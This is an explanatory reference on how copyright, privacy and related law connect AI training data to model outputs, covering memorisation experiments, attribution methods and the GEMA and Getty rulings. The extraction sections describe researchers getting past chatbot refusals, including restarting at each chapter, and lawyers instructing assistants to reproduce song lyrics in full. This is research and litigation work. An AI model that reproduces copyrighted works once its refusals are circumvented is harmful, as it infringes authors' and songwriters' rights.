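# How the law links AI training data to model outputs: copyright, privacy, publicity and child protection compared

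## How training shapes outputs, and what the law means by cause

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train them by running a very large collection of existing material, the training data, through the program and adjusting the program until it can produce more material of the same kind. Much of this material is either under copyright to owners such as writers and record companies or contains the personal details, voices or photographs of people who may never have heard of the developer. When a model produces something unlawful or harmful, the person who complains will often point to the training data, and a judge or regulator has to decide whether and how the data contributed to the output.

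*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than one hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Privacy regulators, judges in cases about a person's face or voice, and criminal courts that deal with images of child abuse have also faced the problem of linking training data to outputs, and they handle it differently. The difficulty comes partly from how training works and partly from what lawyers mean by "cause".

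### Training, weights and sampling

The simplest model is a formula such as 2x + 5, an example from *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that advises Congress on copyright. The formula has the form ax + b, and the numbers a and b determine the output for any input x. Changing them from 2 and 5 to 4 and 7 gives a different output for the same input. A neural network, the type of program behind today's generative models, is a far larger formula with billions of such numbers, called model weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is useless.

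For a language model, training is a long guessing exercise. The developer's software feeds in a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The software compares those probabilities with the word that the author actually wrote, then nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the right word likelier:

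new weights = old weights − η × gradient of (−log p)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the correct word, the gradient measures how the penalty −log p changes as each weight moves, and η is a small number that keeps each step short. The Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on it makes "people" slightly more probable after "There are few". But a line by the children's author Lemony Snicket begins "There are few sights sadder", and training on that line adjusts the same weights to favour "sights". The finished weights are the random starting numbers plus the sum of an enormous number of these adjustments, many in opposite directions. Training on Austen's page changes the weights, mixing that change with the changes made by every other passage, and no step stores the page as a document.

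To write, the system uses the formula to turn the user's request (the prompt) into a list of probabilities for the next word. The software picks one of the likelier words, often by a random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. The probabilities come from the training data, but which of the possible sentences appears depends on the prompt and the draw.

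Many training passages each contribute a little to most outputs. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, searched more than five million training passages for those that had most strongly influenced a language model towards particular outputs. A small number of passages had a large share of the influence. Even so, they concluded that the outputs they examined came from many passages together and could not be explained by one passage or a handful.

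Some outputs, by contrast, reproduce a particular piece of training data exactly or nearly so. Memorisation means that a model's weights allow it to do this, and extraction means getting the model to do it. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a test in which researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the opening of Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical but nonsensical sentence that nobody would write by accident. The model put a probability of 20% on "green" after "Colorless" and more than 90% on each word after that, so the single word "Colorless" would produce the whole sentence more than one time in seven. Larger models memorise more readily, as do models trained repeatedly on the same passage. Chomsky's sentence must appear on many web pages, so although the output depends heavily on one work, deleting any one page that quotes it would change almost nothing.

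Developers usually keep training a model after the first stage, called pre-training. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents or pictures of one customer's pet. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, and each example in a set that small presumably has much more influence than one web page among billions. In reinforcement learning, another later stage, developers adjust the weights using rewards for good answers, so an output may depend as much on a human rater's approval as on any document. A different company may also carry out the later stages. For example, Meta published the weights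 of Llama 3, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models.

Retrieval fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds their text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks the assistant Claude which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude generates search queries, the system sends them to a search engine and pulls the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and Claude answers using that text. It is much easier to trace what caused an output with retrieval than with training, because the operator can record which articles the system fetched and run the question again without them.

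### But-for cause and legal cause

Suppose a plumber fits a kitchen tap carelessly, the joint gives way overnight, and water ruins the ceiling of the flat below. Her carelessness is a but-for cause, a factor without which the damage would not have happened. The tenant upstairs hired her because a friend recommended her, so the recommendation is also a but-for cause, but no judge would make the friend pay. To hold someone liable, a court also needs a legal cause (also called proximate cause), which is a but-for cause close enough to the harm for the law to attach responsibility. How close it must be is partly a matter of policy. *Shyam Balganesh Causing Copyright* (2016), a post on the law blog Written Description, describes this second step as requiring that liability also serve the goals of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

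Suppose a hundred households in the building each rinse a little cooking fat into the shared drain over ten years, until the pipe blocks and the ground floor floods. The pipe would still have blocked if any one household had kept its fat out, but not if all of them had. Under the but-for test, no single household is responsible for the flood, yet all of them together are, and the test doesn't settle how much each one owes. Judges do relax the test in some cases, such as the textbook one in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. That helps little with the drain, because no household's fat would have blocked the pipe by itself.

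Training data resemble the drain example with a million or more households, except that here the contributors are the ones complaining. The developer who gathered the material and trained the model is clearly a but-for cause of whatever the model produces, but an individual novelist or photographer cannot show that her work made a difference.

Computer scientists face the same problem. Their standard measure of a training example's effect is "leave-one-out", which means removing the example, training the model again and comparing the results. This is equivalent to the but-for test. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that it takes one retraining for each training example, which is infeasible for large language models, and that the available shortcuts only estimate the answer. Even if retraining were feasible, the measure would still be sensitive to randomness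 in training and would tend to miss effects that examples have only as a group.

What would happen if copyright adopted the but-for test anyway? Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose it: an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in the training data. Write C for the collection of works and g(C) for everything that a model can generate from C. The outputs that infringe a particular work c are then

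g(C) minus g(C without c).

In one of Liang and Lu's versions, the works are pins on a board, and the model can produce any point inside a rubber band stretched round them. Removing a pin at the edge shrinks the band, and the outputs in the lost area depended on that work, while removing a pin in the middle leaves the band where it was. Liang and Lu prove that, as the number of works grows, the share of outputs that depend on any single work falls to zero, provided that extremely unusual works are rare enough. If creators keep producing works far from everything else, some outputs may stay dependent indefinitely.

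A rubber band is a drastic simplification of a neural network, and the rule is a proposal that no court applies. Still, such a rule would clearly favour authors with no near neighbours, because those in a crowded genre could almost never win, however much the genre as a whole had contributed to the model's training.

An obvious fix is to remove works in groups. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, estimates how a model would behave if a whole group, such as an artistic style, had been absent from training. The result then depends on how the group is defined. Removing one photograph changes nothing, while removing every photograph by one person may make imitations of her work worse. Without any photographs there would be no photographic model, but no claimant owns them all.

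*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) offers a more principled boundary: remove the copyrighted work together with everything in the data that derives from it. The "clean room" is the imaginary world in which the developer trained on what remains. Under Cohen's guarantee, any user whose chance of copying in the clean room is at most β has a chance of at most κ of copying in the real world. Removing every copy and adaptation at once would deal with the Chomsky trap, but it requires someone to know which documents derive from which, across billions of documents.

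### Access, similarity and who made the copy

Copyright judges mostly decide cases without any of this. In the United States, a claimant has to show that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. According to Cohen, she proves copying by showing access, meaning that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work, and substantial similarity between the two works. Independent creation is allowed, so a composer who writes the same tune without ever having heard the first does not infringe. Access is the causal half of the test because it shows that the resemblance could have come from the claimant's work, and the degree of similarity makes it believable that it did. Liability is strict, so a person who copies is liable even if she neither intended to nor was careless.

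Judges assess similarity one work at a time. GenLaw, a research project on generative AI and law, concludes in a post on the generative-AI supply chain that an output may in some sense be based on every work in the training data and still infringe none of them. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of music generators, treats this as a shortcoming because similarity does not capture how an output depends on its training data.

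An output can depend on a work in the training data without being similar to it, and the reverse is also possible. Liang and Lu print a passage by ChatGPT that readers of Cormac McCarthy would recognise as an imitation of *The Road*, though it appears nowhere in the book. The passage may well depend on the novel, but it would probably pass the similarity test because copyright protects expression, not style. A near-copy, on the other hand, would be allowed under their rule if the model could have produced it some other way. Judges are less forgiving. Cohen repeats an objection that the scholars Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann made to an earlier proposal of this kind, that it is no defence that the defendant would have copied the same work from somewhere else.

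The remaining question is who did the copying. In training, developers do it themselves when they download, convert and store the works, usually several times over. Outputs are harder, since a user makes the request and a machine responds. US courts handle such cases with a doctrine of volitional conduct, under which a defendant is a direct infringer only if its own act made the copy. The doctrine dates from a 1995 ruling about Netcom, an internet provider whose system had automatically copied a user's postings. The court held that even under strict liability there should be "some element of volition or causation". In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a cable company's remote recording service and found that the person who presses the button supplies the volition.

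Copyhype's *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026) criticises the button version of the volitional conduct test for assuming that every copy has a single author, which lets a company escape liability by designing its service so that the customer acts last. It proposes that courts ask about proximate cause instead, so that designers and operators could share liability. In one appeal summarised by JD Supra, Judge Newman likened volitional conduct to proximate cause, while Judge Walker had reservations about bringing that analysis into a regime of strict liability.

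With AI, the user types a prompt instead of pressing a button. Alhadeff, in *Liability, Authorship, & Symmetrial Causation in AI-Generated Outputs*, compares two users of an image generator who both receive a recognisable Mickey Mouse. One typed "Mickey Mouse"; the other typed "a cartoon mouse". The first looks like the direct cause of the copy. The second didn't ask for Mickey Mouse, but under strict liability a rule that always holds the user liable would cover her too. A rule that always holds the company liable would make it responsible for the first user's deliberate request. GenLaw argues that no single description fits every case. Sometimes the system is a passive tool, sometimes it resembles a broadcaster with a passive audience, and sometimes user and system are like a patron and the painter who carries out the commission. Which one applies depends on the prompt, the design of the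 system and how the company markets it. That seems right, though it gives developers little guidance for planning.

The volition rule matters more than it did a year ago. Justice Scalia, defending it in a 2014 dissent, said that it sorted claims and excused nobody, because those who merely helped would face secondary liability, which is liability for somebody else's infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in *Cox v. Sony*. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that film studios and the image company Midjourney are already arguing over how far that ruling reaches. If it reaches far enough, a claimant who loses on volition may have no other claim.

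### Five links between data and output

A court can connect training data with an unlawful output, or with the model itself, in several ways, few of which require a but-for test. Five of them recur across copyright, privacy, publicity and child protection. The labels are this reference's own, and each stands for a question a court can ask.

- Storage link: does the model itself hold the protected data? A songwriter argues that the weights contain her lyrics because a short prompt brings them back. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to agree only where extraction is straightforward. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.)
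- Resemblance link: is the output too similar to a protected work or a real person? An actor hears an advertisement in a synthetic voice that his friends take for his.
- Market link: does training on works let the model's outputs take the place of those works in the market? A romance novelist loses readers to machine-written romances, none of which copies her plots. The Copyright Office sees a serious risk of this, according to the National Law Review.
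- Origin link: did someone collect or use the data wrongfully, and does that make the resulting model unlawful whatever it outputs? A regulator orders a company to delete a face-recognition model because the company had no right to the photographs.
- Purpose link: did someone design or adapt the tool to produce unlawful things? Police find an image generator that its owner has fine-tuned to make pictures of child abuse.

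A sixth possibility is that the law requires no link to training data, because the output is unlawful however it was made. If a statute forbids images of child sexual abuse whether they are made with a camera, a pencil or a computer, the prosecutor need not prove anything about training data.

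## What experiments can show about which data caused an output

A songwriter who says that a model holds her lyrics and a developer who denies it both need evidence, which researchers can provide through two kinds of experiment. In an extraction experiment, they choose a known text and try to get the model to output it. In an attribution experiment, they start with an output and try to identify the training data that contributed most to it. Extraction gives much firmer results, partly because the researcher knows in advance which text to look for.

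### The probability of a passage

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, so anyone who has the weights can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular passage. The usual test takes 100 tokens from a book, uses the first fifty as the prompt and asks how likely the model is to continue with exactly the next fifty, which is about 38 words. The answer is the product of the fifty token probabilities:

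P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If each of the fifty tokens has a probability of 0.986, P is 0.986⁵⁰, or about one in two. At 0.9 per token, P drops to about one in 200, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. Ordinary prose could continue in many ways after each token, so a high P over fifty tokens almost always means that the model has memorised the passage.

On average, it takes 1/P attempts to get the passage, so two attempts if P is one half and 1,000 if P is 0.1%. Researchers can calculate P without making those attempts, because running the passage through the model once gives all fifty probabilities.

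### Open-weight models

Some developers, Meta among them, publish their models' weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others have used for training. They chose 100 at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. For each book they slid the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1%, then measured how much of the book these passages covered.

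Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books. The most striking exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. Passages with at least a one-in-two chance of appearing covered 43% of the novel, and passages with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%, although Meta had trained the model on both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* but only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from Books3, so an average would hide how much it had memorised of particular books.

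How much of a book is memorised depends as much on the model as on the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%. Models tend to memorise popular books most, probably because passages from them also appear across the web, but nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others.

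Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract the whole of *Harry Potter* in one run, rather than in 38-word passages. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words and let it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which follows several of the most likely continuations at once instead of drawing words at random. This produced an almost exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

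P covers only exact copies, so a version with one comma changed counts as a failure, though few judges would consider that difference important. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, uses beam search to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a near-exact copy. The group found that passages with a P of only about 0.1% often come out almost word for word on the first try, so 1/P can greatly overstate the number of attempts needed.

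### Commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because users see the text but not the probabilities, and developers train many of the models to refuse requests for long stretches of copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. They gave each chatbot the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only stretches of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

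Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Gemini and Grok did so when simply asked, while the researchers had to get past refusals from the other two. Claude also produced at least 94% of each of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, of which only *1984* is still in US copyright. Most of the other runs yielded 10% or less, and none of the four chatbots began to reproduce Milan's *The Duchess War*. But even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words.

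The researchers warn against ranking the four companies on these figures, because they used different settings for each chatbot. The experiment is weak evidence of a threat to book sales, since Claude's copy of *Harry Potter* cost about $120 to produce, but much better evidence of what the weights contain.

Counting matching words also missed some outputs that might matter to a copyright judge. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it scored zero, but it had written a new version of the same scene, with the same doomed knight, Ser Waymar, and the same pale figures coming out of the trees. Copyright can cover more than word-for-word copying, so a count of matching words can't show whether a retelling like this is too close to the original.

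### Ruling out chance

A model can output a text that was not in its training data. Most chatbots will repeat a sentence if asked to, and a model may produce a short or predictable phrase without being given it. Researchers therefore need a control, a text that the model cannot have memorised.

Cooper and colleagues used two controls. They ran their test on novels published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, and found nothing above their threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also ran it on Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages from most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could reproduce only four short passages, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and which Phi 4 almost certainly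 learned elsewhere.

A year later, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turned the control into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They show why it is necessary with an earlier method that searches for a prompt to trigger a chosen sentence. The method gets Llama 2 13B to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but this does not prove that the model memorised the line, because the method also gets it to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after training ended.

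In the formal test, the researcher scores the suspect passage and also a set of passages of the same kind and length that were certainly not in the training data. The score is normally the passage's probability. The test then gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

If the suspect passage beats all 99 controls, p is 1/100, meaning that a passage from outside the training data would do that well at most one time in a hundred. On Wikipedia articles, the model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from its training data, but also 1.8% of comparable passages from outside it. So roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are not evidence of memorisation.

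Fifty-token passages are far harder to produce by chance. For books in Llama 3.1 70B, the highest-scoring control passages had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore be good evidence of memorisation, even though ordinary sampling would practically never produce it. Cooper and colleagues use "extractable memorization" only for passages that have higher probabilities than the controls and are nearly certain to come out within a realistic number of attempts. The distinction between memorised and extractable passages could decide a case under the approach Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take, because a passage can be provably in the weights and still be far from straightforward to extract.

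### Tracing an output back to its sources

Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for large models, but researchers can run a version of it on small ones by removing a batch of training images at a time. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) tested an image generator trained on about 100,000 captioned images. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that an attribution method had ranked as most influential. They then retrained the model from scratch and measured how much worse it was at reproducing the generated image. This is the best test available, but it required too much computation to run on the widely used generator Stable Diffusion.

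Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose the training set has N items and z is one of them. Removing z makes the model worse at producing a given output by approximately

(1/N) × ∇L(output) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training penalty. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how training on z pushed the weights, and ∇L(output) is the equivalent for the output. If the two push the weights in similar directions, z helped the model towards the output, and removing z will make the output less likely. H is a table that corrects for some weights being more sensitive than others. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore have to use rough substitutes. The formula also assumes that removing z barely moves the weights, which becomes less reliable as the removed group grows. Grosse and colleagues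 used this method to search five million passages.

Unlearning runs the experiment backwards. The researcher adjusts the model to forget the generated image, then checks which training images the model now represents less well. The idea is that the images that suffer most are the likeliest sources. Because this means checking every training image for every output, Wang and colleagues used the slow method to train a fast one. They ranked training images by unlearning for about 5,000 generated images, then trained a similarity search to predict the rankings. Their results on the small generator were:

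| Method | Time per output | Storage | Rise in error after removing its top 4,000 images (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | none | 3.5 |
| Influence functions (the D-TRAK version) | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 9.6 |
| Unlearning (improved version) | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 10.7 |
| Trained similarity search | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 9.4 |

The generator needs 21.5 seconds to make an image, and the whole training set takes up 19 GB. Image services charge perhaps five to ten cents a picture, so only the last method could run on every sale. Unlearning also scales badly. Stable Diffusion's makers drew on a collection of hundreds of millions of images, and at the small experiment's speed per image, checking 400 million would take more than a year for a single output. Wang and colleagues therefore ran unlearning on only the 100,000 likeliest candidates per output and checked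 whether their fast search ranked them similarly. It often did, but nobody has checked either ranking by retraining.

All of these methods need the training data, and influence functions and unlearning also need the weights. An illustrator suing a company will usually have neither. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for outsiders. The method uses an AI model to describe each picture as a list of traits, such as objects, materials and patterns, and ranks possible sources by how many traits they share with the output. The paper tests it on images in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The ranking is easy to explain to a jury, but it is only evidence that the images resemble the output. Concluding that they caused it is a guess unless someone removes them and retrains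 the model.

### Removal as a legal rule

Liang and Lu propose making the removal experiment the legal test. They accept that retraining is usually infeasible and suggest unlearning or influence functions instead. A court could also compare models trained separately. If a model that wasn't trained on the plaintiff's book produces much the same output, the book wasn't essential to it. The tests on Coates's book come close to such a comparison. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of the book, while Phi 4 could reproduce only the quotations in it, so Llama's ability to reproduce Coates's own sentences probably depended on his book being in its training data.

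The rule works poorly for widely quoted works. In the 2025 experiments, the seven largest models all reproduced the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that appear all over the web. If a developer deleted the novel, its model could still learn those lines from reviews and quotation sites. The output would then not depend on the novel, so a word-for-word copy of Morrison's best-known sentences would be lawful. Unless the developer also removed every quotation, as in Cohen's clean room, the rule would give the most quoted writers the least protection.

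One of their theorems implies a related problem. If an infringing output joins the collection of works, the range of lawful outputs grows, because the model now has a second source for the same material. So a company could weaken an author's claim by publishing imitations and training its next model on them.

If 5,000 painters work in much the same loose watercolour style and a generator learns to imitate it, no single painter would have a claim, though all 5,000 together might. Liang and Lu let groups claim together and prove that a group can have a claim over outputs that no member could claim alone. But they suspect that a group of any fixed size would lose its claim as the number of works keeps growing. A group large enough to win would also control a style, which copyright does not protect.

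### What a court can learn

An extraction that outperforms a proper control is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data and that the weights still hold it. It doesn't settle whether the model is legally a copy of the work, on which a German and an English court have disagreed, or whether memorised details about a person are personal data. It also doesn't show where the developer got the text. If only famous lines come out, the developer can plausibly say that it never had the book and that the model learned them from web pages. That explanation is much harder to believe if the model reproduces an obscure paragraph.

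A failed extraction proves very little about whether a model has memorized a text. Researchers who prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens at a time extracted about 12.5% of *Beloved*, but with 800 tokens they extracted nearly 80%. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues got more of the text by starting afresh at each chapter. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial models that had shown almost no recall of them. About 61% of those passages appeared in neither of two very large collections of web text. A developer who shows a judge that a chatbot declines to recite a novel has therefore shown that a safeguard works, but very little about whether the model's weights encode the novel's text.

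A result for one book is also poor evidence about another. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues argue in the 2025 study that class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of all, suit memorisation claims badly. Each book needs its own test on each model. Their experiments on 200 books took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and at that rate all of Books3 would take about a thousand years. A large company, unlike an author, could spread the work over thousands of processors.

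Attribution gives a court less evidence. The fast search ranks images, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the size of each image's influence and whether that influence came from a few images or a great many. An image can therefore rank first even if it made almost no difference. An expert could truthfully testify that a photographer's picture ranked first out of 400 million without knowing whether the output would have changed without it. The evidence is better when a company has fine-tuned a generator on a few dozen pictures by one illustrator, because an expert with access to the original model can repeat the fine-tuning without her pictures and compare the results.

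## GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI: does a model contain the works it learned from?

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a trained model contains the works it learned from. On 4 November the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs belonging to the picture agency Getty Images. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs. This question matters to copyright owners because it determines whether they can challenge the model itself. If a model is a copy, the company that keeps it on a server is copying, even if no user ever asks for the work or the training took place on another continent.

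### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued the Irish and American companies that offer ChatGPT. It chose songs that most Germans know, including "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei".

GEMA's lawyers ran the extraction themselves, using simple prompts. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lists prompts asking for a song's lyrics, its chorus and its first verse. The lawyers put some of these to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and others to custom assistants built on GPT-4o, which they had instructed to be experts who knew every song lyric and could reproduce it correctly and completely. They had also switched off web search, so ChatGPT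 could not have looked the words up. It produced the lyrics with some changes and a few inventions, but the court found the originals still recognisable.

Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. The only explanation for the matching outputs other than memorisation was therefore coincidence, which the judges ruled out because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The judges did not run a control of the kind that researchers use. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, Wyczik (2025) objects that some matches were as short as a 25-word chorus. Wyczik wants courts to ask for repeated extraction, longer passages and measured probabilities.

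A controlled experiment would have been better evidence, but it probably would not have changed this finding. Even if a model that had never seen the song gave each of the chorus's roughly 35 tokens a one-in-two chance, it would produce the 25-word chorus by luck only about once in 34 billion attempts. The experiment would have been more useful for measuring how often an ordinary user would get the lyrics.

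OpenAI's main defence was that its models don't store songs. It said their weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data, and GEMA could not identify any part of the model as the song "Männer". The court held that this did not matter, because under German law a reproduction needs a physical embodiment of the work from which people can perceive it, directly or with technical help. The lyrics were embodied because the model could output them, and users could perceive them through the chatbot. The court did not have to decide how the weights do this, and GEMA did not have to locate the lyrics among them. The judges compared the model with an MP3 file, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. An MP3 discards part of a recording and keeps numbers from which a player rebuilds something that listeners recognise as the song.

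The law firm Simmons & Simmons rejects the comparison in *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), arguing that an MP3 gives the same result every time, while a language model works with probabilities. According to the judgment, GEMA argued that a trained model always yields the same probabilities for the same prompt. GEMA said that only the random draw varies, and that OpenAI chose to add that draw and could switch it off. GEMA's argument seems stronger, since the beam search that recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel used no random draw.

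OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception, an EU copyright rule that permits copying for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The court agreed that training language models generally falls within the scope of the rule. It found that the exception covers collecting web pages and converting them into machine-readable text, because a developer makes those copies to prepare an analysis. The exception does not cover the copy of "Atemlos" that ends up in the weights, because that copy does not prepare any analysis. In the judges' view, data mining extracts information such as rules of syntax, common terms and relationships of meaning, and a developer may turn that information into weights. They considered that storing a whole lyric in the weights goes further and cuts into the songwriter's market.

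Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court rejected OpenAI's call for a more innovation-friendly reading because it thought the wording was too clear. It also rejected the idea that songwriters who let their lyrics appear online had silently agreed to AI training.

This distinction is hard for developers to apply because nobody can say in advance exactly which works a model will memorise. A company can lawfully copy a million songs into its training data and discover afterwards that the model unlawfully contains some of them. GEMA had opted out on behalf of its members, but the ruling seems to imply that a songwriter who never opted out could make the same claim about a memorised lyric, because an opt-out matters only where the exception applies.

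Finally, OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because the model produces nothing until someone types a prompt. The court held that responsibility depended on who controlled the act. It accepted that a user who provokes an output can take that control away from the company, but found that a user who simply asks for a song's lyrics does not. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and run it, and the model determined the content of the answer. The American rule on volitional conduct, in the version that looks to who pressed the button, would probably treat the user who asks for "Männer" by name as the one who made the copy.

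GEMA won on everything except its claim that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by putting their names to garbled lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its models and in its answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which have yet to be set. OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the argument will probably centre on whether memorisation is reproduction. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the ban if it puts up security of €200,000 for each of the ban's two parts.

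The Munich judges declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, although both sides had suggested it, because they thought the EU rules were clear enough. The Court of Justice will soon rule on a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini, and the court's adviser has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

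### The second Munich ruling

On 31 July 2026 GEMA won again in the same court, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) names "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5" among the songs at issue. The court again held that memorisation in the model was a reproduction, and it compared the model with JPEG images as well as MP3s. When Meese wrote about the OpenAI case, the Suno case was before the same chamber. The second ruling therefore shows that the Munich judges have kept their view, but not that other German judges share it.

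Suno had trained its model in the United States, but the court held that the German law on collecting societies entitled GEMA to a judgment in Germany. It then applied US law to the US copying. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges spent thirty pages on fair use, the US defence that weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. They found against Suno, which had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions. GEMA persuaded a European court to rule directly on training done abroad, which Getty could not do in London.

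### What was left of Getty's case

Getty originally alleged that Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion, had trained the model on millions of photographs from its websites without permission. But British copyright covers copying in the United Kingdom, and by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there. It dropped the training claim, which also ended a related claim about its database. It also dropped its claim about infringing images, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains. The court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later required wording to that effect in her formal order.

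The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. British law forbids anyone to import, possess or deal in an article if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". The rule exists for goods such as pirated books printed overseas. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

Getty argued that if Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in London, it would have infringed by storing Getty's photographs on its computers for training. On this argument, making the model in Britain would have infringed, so the model was an infringing copy. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* states that Getty never contended that the model stored any of its works. Getty's argument concerned how Stability had made the model, whatever the weights contained, although lawyers often cite the case as a ruling on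 storage.

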